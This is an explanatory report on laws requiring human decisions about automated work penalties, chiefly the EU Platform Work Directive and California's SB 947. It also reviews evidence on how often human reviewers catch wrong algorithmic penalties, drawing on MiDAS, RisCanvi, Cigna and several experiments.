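The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU had separated these changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to adopt them before August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are therefore law, while the proposed changes to Article 22 are not.

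Older systems may have longer to comply. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market or in use before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's May draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas reports that the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period, so an organisation with an older system would need to check the amended article. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such grace period.

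The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. They are not binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. For now, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guideline on human oversight under Article 14.

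The technical standards are also incomplete. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider's system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three drafts open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and most of the others were still in preparation. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

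A standard for human oversight is difficult to write because it has to define when oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the same difficulty in judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system well enough. A provider can easily show that a stop button works, but it has to test real overseers to find out whether they would notice a wrong suspension.

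## Penalties at work that a person must decide

The AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but it generally lets a penalty take effect before anyone has approved it. Article 22 of the GDPR also allows this where an exception applies. Two newer laws on work are stricter. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to make suspension and similar decisions on work platforms. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing employees based solely on software output, starting on 1 July 2027.

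### Suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The rule has no exception for contractual necessity or explicit consent, so a platform that could justify automatic suspensions under Article 22 of the GDPR would still need a person to decide on each one.

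The rule also has no exception for emergencies or short blocks. A platform breaches it by letting software block a driver and reviewing the case afterwards, even if the driver committed fraud.

The directive's rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. They also cover simple software, because they apply to any electronic system that takes or supports decisions that significantly affect people working through the platform. A platform that replaced its trained model with a fixed formula could escape the AI Act, but the directive would still apply. The directive covers only digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to help organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online. It therefore does not cover an ordinary employer whose clocking-in system issues warnings.

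The directive does not define how much a person has to do to "take" a decision. Courts would probably reject a platform's argument that a dispatcher who approves 240 suspensions without opening a file has taken 240 decisions, since the rule would then achieve very little. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has already dismissed Uber's reviews as symbolic under the GDPR. Recital 48 also presents the rule as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards, so it would be odd if the rule required less human involvement than the GDPR does.

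Article 10 also requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee the software, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. It protects them against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. A dispatcher who cancels many suspensions should therefore not receive a poor appraisal for slowing the process down. The AI Act has similar requirements for competence and authority, but its Article 26 does not protect overseers against reprisals.

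At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions that its systems make or support affect the people who work through it. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results, which couriers and authorities can also request. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. An evaluation can expose patterns that a dispatcher who sees one case at a time would miss.

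### Lower scores and withheld shifts

Whether software may still lower the courier's score or withhold shifts depends on what counts as restricting an account. Recital 46 describes a restriction as "any limitation imposed on that person's ability to perform platform work through the account", expressly including limits on access to work assignments.

A platform that withholds all evening shifts from couriers with scores below 80 limits their access to work assignments, so a person must decide in each case. A person need not decide when a score falls from 92 to 87 and nothing else changes, because the platform hasn't limited anything.

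It is harder to say whether the courier who falls to 78 and loses first choice of shifts has suffered a restriction, because this courier can still take whatever shifts are left. The directive's list of decisions made by automated systems also mentions "access to and the organisation of work assignments" separately from restricting an account. A platform could rely on that distinction. It could also point out that every order given to one courier is unavailable to the others, and that nobody expects a dispatcher to approve each allocation.

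But the loss of first choice differs from routine allocation because the platform imposes it on a particular person for supposed poor performance, and it continues from week to week. If it noticeably lowers the courier's earnings, the recital's wording fits quite well, and the loss could also count as an "equivalent detriment", with the same result. No court has decided the point, so it is safer to let software calculate the score and have a dispatcher decide whether a fall below 80 should lead to any penalty.

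Article 11 of the directive requires a platform to give written reasons when it refuses to pay for work, but Article 10(5) does not list such refusals among the decisions a person must make. The directive may therefore allow software to withhold the fee for a single delivery, unless the detriment is equivalent to that of a restriction. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to deductions from pay.

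### Reasons, review and redress

Couriers must learn on their first working day at the latest which main parameters the system uses, how heavily it weighs them and on what grounds the platform may restrict an account. After a decision, Article 11 gives them several further rights:

- an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a contact person with whom they can discuss it
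- written reasons for a restriction, suspension, termination or refusal of pay, no later than the day it takes effect
- a review on request, with a precise written reply within two weeks
- correction of a decision that infringes their rights, or compensation if correction is impossible.

These rights apply even if a person made the decision, as long as software supported it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 and so removes that article's safeguards.

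Article 11 gives a platform two weeks from a worker's request for review to reply, but if the decision infringed the worker's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it within two weeks of adopting it. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but if the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the correction is due by 15 March. A platform that replies and corrects the decision on 24 March would meet the first deadline and miss the second by nine days. It would do better to aim to reply within two weeks of the suspension.

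A courier who earns EUR 500 a week loses EUR 1,000 in a two-week suspension. Article 18 requires member states to provide for adequate compensation when a platform infringes rights under the directive.

Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as business users under Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, an earlier law with its own fairness and transparency rules for how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. Article 10(5) still applies to these people, so a human must make any decision to suspend them.

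Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern data protection. They can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of EUR 20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Transposition at the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring laws implementing the directive into force, and most did not. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported on 1 December, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, that about half of the remaining 24 states were debating legislation.

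The press count after the deadline was slightly higher than Human Rights Watch's. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver on 3 December, reported that all but four states had missed it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian version published the next day, names Lithuania as the fourth country. Lithuania may have completed its law after Human Rights Watch finished counting, or the two counts may use different criteria. The Hungarian news site 444, also citing EUobserver, adds that about ten more states had closed consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive.

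The delay matters because a courier generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. A courier in Milan can rely on the Italian law, while one in Berlin still depends mainly on the GDPR and existing German law, although German courts must now interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. A platform that operates in several countries has to check the rules in each, which may be stricter than the directive because it sets only a minimum.

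Member states that are late in implementing the Platform Work Directive risk fines, because the European Commission can start infringement proceedings and eventually take them to the Court of Justice. In 2025 the Court fined Germany EUR 34 million for its delay with the directive on whistleblowers, according to Human Rights Watch, which suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform work rules. Others are close to finishing. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main provisions of the Czech draft to apply from 1 January 2027. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the bill as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other sectors, Europinione reports. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for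 lowering the protection that platform workers already have.

### The two tiers of SB 947

Under the final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for disciplinary or termination decisions. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information. The statute lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. An employer that cannot corroborate the output must leave it out of the decision. The same applies if the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

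A human must corroborate the system's output before the employer gives the employee the decision. With the decision, the employer must provide a separate written notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. On request, the employee receives a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

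How much a reviewer discovers depends on what the data show. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost a bonus. A reviewer who watched the recording would see the other car, so the original data would be enough to reveal the error. A reviewer who checks only our courier's delivery times would find nothing wrong, because the times are correct and do not show the restaurant's delay. The statute permits that narrow check, although a reviewer who knows about restaurant delays could reject the output as incomplete.

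Earlier versions of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final amendments reduced this to the duty to corroborate, and reduced the right to a copy of up to 12 months of data to the right to a description.

The definition of an automated decision system covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produce a simplified output such as a score. It excludes calculators and databases. A trained productivity score qualifies. Software that only subtracts ten dollars for each late arrival may count as a calculator, but an employer should be cautious about assuming so. According to an employer-side summary in the National Law Review, attendance analytics could fall under the law.

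### The word "primarily"

The statute does not define "primarily". Suppose a warehouse employee has a productivity score of 41 out of 100. A manager who dismisses the employee after reading only that score relies solely on the system, which is unlawful. A manager who also glances at last year's appraisal probably relies primarily on the score and must have someone corroborate it. A manager who dismisses the employee mainly because two colleagues complained about unsafe driving, with the score as a minor point, probably does not have to seek corroboration or provide a notice.

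The statute does not set a test for whether an employer relied primarily on a system. One possible test is whether the employer would have made the same decision without the system's output. The statute does place the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules. Both will be difficult to prove for an employer that has no records of its reasons.

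Even this provision is worded inconsistently. It shifts the burden after proof that the system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the statute refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier version. An employer could argue that the shift does not apply to dismissals, but the same sentence also mentions termination, so a court may well treat the wording as a drafting error.

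In doubtful cases, the employer loses little by having a person corroborate the decision. Giving the notice is riskier, because the employer must state that it relied primarily on software, and an employee could use that statement against it.

### Gig workers and enforcement

The final text excludes gig workers through its definitions. Earlier versions protected any "worker", including independent contractors, and covered deactivation, but the final version protects an "employee" and covers only discipline and termination. It contains no specific carve-out for gig workers, although a worker-side commentary in the National Law Review describes one. A courier whom a platform wrongly treats as self-employed might still qualify, since the statute defines "employ" broadly as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work". But that courier would first have to establish employee status, whereas a courier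 in Italy is protected against automatic suspension whether employed or self-employed.

The law also does not apply where a collective agreement clearly waives it, sets the terms of work and provides protection from algorithmic management. Certain uses needed to meet federal aircraft, defence or space requirements are exempt too.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law. The civil penalty is USD 500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 40 people would owe USD 20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Courts can also order an employer to stop violating the law and award punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier version let workers sue for themselves, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, a Senate committee analysis, but the final text does not. Employees may try to use the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets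 them sue for civil penalties on California's behalf. The worker-side commentary's objection is that employees still cannot claim lost wages or damages for distress under SB 947.

### The vetoed bill and the privacy regulations

SB 947 is Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. He also criticised the ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because he considered ratings a useful way to reward good employees. SB 947 therefore drops the notices before use, the notices to job applicants and the restriction on ratings. Under the bill, an employee can still lose a job over customer reviews, as long as a person has corroborated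 the result.

Businesses subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act must also follow the state privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions, even though SB 947 excuses employers that follow its notice rules from similar notice duties in other state laws. The regulations cover significant decisions, including suspensions and terminations, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give people notice before use, access to information and a right to opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. That review happens only on request, whereas SB 947 requires a person to act before the decision.

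The privacy regulations also cover independent contractors, so they can apply to the gig workers whom SB 947 leaves out. The regulations do not treat the technology as replacing human judgement if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other relevant information and can change the decision. Meeting this standard takes more than corroborating the output from the same data.

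### Both laws side by side

| | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone who works through a digital labour platform in the EU, including the self-employed | Employees of private and public employers |
| Penalties covered | Restriction, suspension, termination and anything equally harmful | Discipline and termination |
| What the person must do | Take the decision | Corroborate it, if the employer relied primarily on software |
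| What the penalised person receives | Written reasons, a contact person and a review within two weeks (except business users) | A notice, a contact person and a description of the data |
| Consequences of a breach | Correction or compensation; fines up to the GDPR limit | USD 500 per violation; court orders, punitive damages and legal fees |
| Position in early December 2026 | Four states on time, by the press count | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

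Neither law is stricter in every respect. For example, a first written warning is a disciplinary decision in California, so software may not issue it alone. Under the directive, a warning that leaves the courier's account and work unchanged probably needs no human decision.

### The employers' objections and the unions' replies

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would burden businesses of every size, regulate even low-risk software and expose small employers to expensive lawsuits. It also feared that companies would stop developing tools that could reduce bias. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Uber and Lyft among the registered opponents.

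These objections concern the June version, and later amendments addressed some of them. Under the final law, using a tool to plan lunch breaks requires neither corroboration nor notice, because both duties apply only to disciplinary or termination decisions. The litigation concern has more force while the meaning of "primarily" is unclear, though the lack of a direct right to sue limits it.

The California Federation of Labor Unions and its allies replied that the bill lets employers keep their software and requires human involvement only where someone's livelihood is at stake. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20 per cent, or 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. The figure covers raises as well as dismissals, so it does not measure how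 many penalties software imposes alone.

Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups in Europe have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation argues that every delay denies millions of workers basic rights while intrusive algorithmic management spreads. On the day of the deadline, the Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

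## What the evidence shows about human reviewers

Requiring human review of penalties protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong penalty and is willing to stop it. Records from a few public bodies and companies show how often their staff changed a computer's result. Michigan also re-examined its cases later, which revealed how many wrong findings its staff had approved. Most of this evidence dates from before 2025, and it comes from welfare, prisons and health insurance rather than platforms or employers.

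### How often staff change the result

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres throughout Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the system gave each answer to 24 questions between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third, where they had hardly any access to training or subsidised jobs. Some points resembled a penalty for the wrong attitude, although the profiles were officially meant only to direct help to the right people. For example, people who said it was the job centre's task to find them work received 7 points.

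The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's proposed profile. *Poland*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports early statistics indicating that clerks changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to move a person to another profile, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

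The clerks' acceptance did not mean that they trusted the system. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. The override rate may understate the clerks' influence. Clerks had to match each person's own account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options, and they could change the score by choosing a different option, without refusing a profile.

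Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter risk factors, such as a history of violence. The program then rates the risk that a prisoner will, for example, reoffend or break the terms of a temporary release. About 100 "validators" decide whether the rating fits the person, and the result helps determine who gets prison leave or parole. A prisoner kept inside because of a wrong rating is seriously disadvantaged, although for predicted rather than past conduct.

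Staff had contradicted RisCanvi in only 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,870 times, according to a December 2021 report in the newspaper La Vanguardia cited by the Spanish magazine Telos. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan justice official estimated that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result in at least 95 per cent of cases.

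*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research for the Catalan government, measured how well RisCanvi had predicted what people released in 2015 would do by 2020. Of those who returned to prison for a violent offence, the tool's full version had rated about 72 per cent as low or medium risk. Of those who did not, it had rated about 10 per cent as high risk. These error rates are well above 3.2 per cent, but they don't prove that the validators were careless. A validator could not know what a prisoner would do years later, whereas a dispatcher can check today whether a courier's delivery was late. The error rates and the 3.2 per cent figure also cover different groups and periods.

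In the table, two invented systems have the same low override rate but very different results.

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 300 |
| Proposals that reviewers stop, all of them wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3.3% |
| Wrong penalties that take effect | 0 | 290 |

A high override rate does not prove that review is good either, because reviewers may be cancelling correct penalties. To interpret the rate, an organisation has to know how many of the proposed penalties were wrong, and it cannot work this out from its log of overrides. The Polish and Catalan figures therefore show that staff rarely disagreed with the computer, but not how often they should have.

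### Approving without opening the file

The time a reviewer spends on a case can be more informative than the override rate. The US newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records from the health insurer Cigna showing that its doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per request would have taken 25,000 hours.

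Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims in which the diagnosis was not on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 cases took 10 seconds. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing the number of cases each had handled.

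Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

No doctor can assess medical necessity in 1.2 seconds, so the average is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. However, nobody has established how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and an unpaid medical bill is not a penalty for misconduct. One patient's case shows what a proper review could find. Cigna refused to cover his USD 350 blood test, and a second doctor there upheld the denial when he appealed. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

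### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

The most useful field record comes from the US state of Michigan, which used a computer system called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims and impose penalties. The system decided many cases entirely by itself, and started others before referring them to an investigator. The state later re-examined both groups, and its Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

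| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that the state reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (calculated) | About 34,200 | About 9,900 |

A fraud finding was thus roughly half as likely to be wrong if an investigator had dealt with it, but the re-examination still overturned more than four in ten of the investigators' findings. Both figures cover only people who had not appealed, and another 4,955 cases from the same period had gone through appeals.

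Press reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from an incomplete review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. By then the state had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final figure of 85 per cent for fully automated findings is better to quote because it is based on more cases.

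In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. This matters for the design of a review because intent is hard to infer from payment records. A computer can find that a claimant received USD 300 too much in March, but a person usually has to ask the claimant why.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent, according to its interim announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of these reversals, the error staff had missed was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned USD 6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged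 over all 13 weeks, her wages come to USD 500 a week, so she appears to have worked the whole time she was claiming.

Averaging was the agency's practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who applied it correctly would have reached the same wrong result as the computer. Staff could have avoided these errors only by questioning the method or asking the employer for weekly figures, which the agency says employers often did not provide.

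In another 15 per cent of the reversals, or about 1,030 cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the decisive information was already on file but had arrived after the original decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the computer system, MiDAS, also often lacked facts it needed when it accused people. It cites records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to a fault in importing data as the cause.

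The error rate was about half as high when investigators reviewed the accusations, but those cases may have differed from the start. Suppose the investigators received 100 accusations of the same quality as the fully automated ones, with 85 wrong and 15 right. If they confirmed all 15 right ones, they would have had to reject 73 of the wrong ones and confirm the other 12 to end up with 44 per cent wrong. That would be a good catch rate of 86 per cent. But if only 44 of every 100 accusations they received were wrong, they could have confirmed every one and produced the same figure. The state did not publish how many accusations the investigators rejected, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

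The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have made every determination, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The announcements do not give an error rate for these newer decisions. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that came before them. This figure includes decisions that did not involve fraud, and people who appeal often bring new facts, but it suggests that replacing the computer with staff did not end the agency's errors.

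### Experiments with wrong or biased advice

Researchers can avoid Michigan's selection problem by deliberately giving people wrong or biased advice. Two 2025 experiments did this with recommendations presented as coming from AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations. The simulated recommendations varied in how strongly they favoured particular racial groups. Participants chose the groups at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants preferred the favoured group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

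The participants were not deciding about real jobs. Because the applicants were of similar quality, no single choice was clearly wrong, and the bias was visible only across many choices. The same would be true of a penalty system that treated one group of couriers more harshly, so a dispatcher who saw one plausible suspension at a time would have little chance of noticing.

Experienced professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The 1,400 participants, who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.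 The fair system led to less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

An older Dutch study is more favourable to human reviewers. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias. They checked whether people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, despite warning signs from another source. They found no such difference in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the other two.

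A reviewer who follows bad advice equally often from a computer and from a human expert shows no special deference to computers, but still approves wrong penalties. The comparison with a human adviser is therefore of limited use to an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness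 might fade once the scandal is forgotten.

A broader comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

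These experiments used older AI systems than today's, and most did not concern penalties. The pattern still suggests that it is useful to ask what information or abilities any reviewer has that the system lacks. A dispatcher who can telephone the restaurant can learn something the software doesn't know, but one who spends two minutes per case looking at the same score and delivery times as the software probably can't, and may undo correct penalties as well as wrong ones.

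### Reviewers who did notice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes reviewers who resisted wrong scores in real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls need an investigation, and a computer gives them a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some of the scores shown to staff wrong. The researchers could calculate the correct scores and check how staff had responded to the wrong ones.

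Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case. Because the fault occurred by accident during normal work, the study is stronger evidence about actual practice than an online experiment. But it covers only one office, and the staff did not catch every wrong score.

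Reviewers in both Allegheny County and Michigan could disagree with the computer, but the Allegheny hotline staff also had a reason to, because they had information that did not depend on the faulty score. Michigan's investigators often worked with the same averaged wages as the computer, and many had not obtained the claimant's account.

People with relevant experience also performed better in an experiment based on RisCanvi. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Some participants were online workers with no particular expertise, and others were students and practitioners of data science, criminology or social work, including professionals who use RisCanvi at work. Participants could revise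 their predictions after seeing a score from a machine-learning version of the tool.

All groups became somewhat more accurate with the score, and the specialists were more accurate than the online workers. In focus groups, the professionals rejected full automation but valued the tool for training, consistency and a second look at difficult cases. These findings support using such scores as advice. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a score is wrong, because participants generally moved towards the algorithm's prediction, which helps only if the algorithm is usually right. Participants also knew that no prisoner would suffer from a mistake, as Portela and colleagues acknowledge.

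### Why reviewers approve wrong penalties

Lack of time is the most obvious cause of rubber-stamping. Polish clerks had too little time, and Cigna's doctors could not have read the files at the pace they worked. Adding staff helps only if managers let reviewers spend more time on each case. A monthly scorecard that counts closed cases discourages reviewers from spending ten minutes on a check, even if the written procedure requires it.

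Disagreeing can also take the reviewer more effort than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Many penalty systems have a similar imbalance, such as when a dispatcher can approve a suspension with one click but must write a justification to cancel it. An organisation that wants written reasons should ask for them after approvals too.

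The risk of blame also pushes reviewers to accept the computer's decision. A Polish clerk who accepted a wrong profile could point to the computer, while one who changed it had to defend the change personally. Similarly, if a courier turns out to be a fraudster, the manager will ask which dispatcher cancelled the suspension, but the manager may never hear about an honest courier who was suspended. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores despite needing approval, so these pressures do not always prevent overrides, but an organisation has no reason to add to them. The Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers who override the software is useful in practice because it reduces the personal risk of doing so.

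Reviewers may also miss errors because the software rarely makes them. If 1 in 200 proposed penalties is wrong and a reviewer handles 40 a day, they meet one wrong penalty a week on average. After dozens of correct cases in a row, they come to expect the next one to be correct. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a related effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Participants searched images for a target object, as baggage screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Judging a case file is a different task, so these percentages do not carry over to penalties, but the experiment helps to explain why even conscientious reviewers can miss rare errors.

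Even careful review doesn't help if the file lacks the decisive fact. Cigna's doctors did not see patients' records, and some claimants in Michigan had an explanation that nobody had heard. Similarly, a dispatcher whose file does not show the restaurant's delay will approve the courier's penalty whether the review takes ten seconds or ten minutes, though the longer review will look more careful.

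The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. If the screen first shows "fraud risk: high", the reviewer may treat a cancelled trip as confirmation, although the same trip would have looked ordinary without the label. Portela and colleagues let participants make their own prediction, then revise it after seeing the algorithm's. This gives people something to compare with the score, but participants still moved towards the algorithm's prediction, so this order at best reduces the problem. It also takes more time, because reviewers have to form their own view of every case.

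These causes call for different remedies. More staff will not correct a wrong rule such as Michigan's averaging of wages, and better data will not help if a doctor never opens the file. Retraining reviewers is often the cheapest response to a very low override rate, but it may not be the right one, so an organisation should first find out which causes apply.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

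The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The second is that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because a government can adopt an unreliable system and point to the official who is supposed to correct it. The agency and the software company also escape responsibility, because that official is blamed for errors.

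Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

The evidence supports part of Green's first claim, but "unable" is too strong as a general description of reviewers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination, and 44 per cent of the Michigan findings that had gone to an investigator were still wrong. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, however, did catch errors under ordinary working conditions. Reviewers can catch errors if they have independent information about the case and can act on it, and they often fail if they do not.

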